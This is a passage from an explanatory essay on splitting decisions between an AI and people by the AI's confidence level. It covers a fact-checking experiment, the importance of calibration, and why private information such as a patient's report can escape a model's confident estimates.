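| The AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its estimate | 75.1% |

In the best arrangement, the AI decides whenever its estimate is below 33% or above 69%. Dividing the cases accounts for 1.5 of the 1.8 points gained over the AI alone. A second experiment with new participants found no significant difference between the last two arrangements.

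That experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. In their August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, the best arrangement would still give people a substantial share of the statements, though far fewer than with GPT-4o, and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

People in this arrangement never have to decide when to overrule a confident AI, but they need to know the task well enough to judge the hardest cases. Whoever sets the cutoffs must know how often people are right at each level of the AI's confidence, and the AI's stated probabilities must match how often it is right.

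Private information creates a more serious problem, because a model's confidence can't reflect a fact missing from its inputs. The formula gave the professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema, so under this arrangement nobody would have asked the doctor about the broken leg. People in the fact-checking experiment could search the web for evidence the AI lacked, but on average they made its confident answers worse. That result is a good reason to automate fact-checking, but a much weaker reason to automate a bleeding score, where the extra evidence may be something only the patient can report.

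A result from Alur and colleagues supports this worry. A program used 33 features of photographs to predict whether groups of people had escaped from a puzzle room, and nearly all its estimates were close to 0 or 1. People who looked at the whole photograph were less accurate overall, but their opinions still added information about the photographs with the most extreme estimates. The program was right only 72% of the time, so its estimates were far too extreme, and with well-calibrated probabilities many of these cases would have gone to people anyway. A hospital could run the same check on its own confident predictions before it stopped asking nurses about them. For the patient with a bleeding score of 1, it would have to find out how often nurses had learned something that changed the outlook for patients rated safe, and its records may never have included what those patients said.
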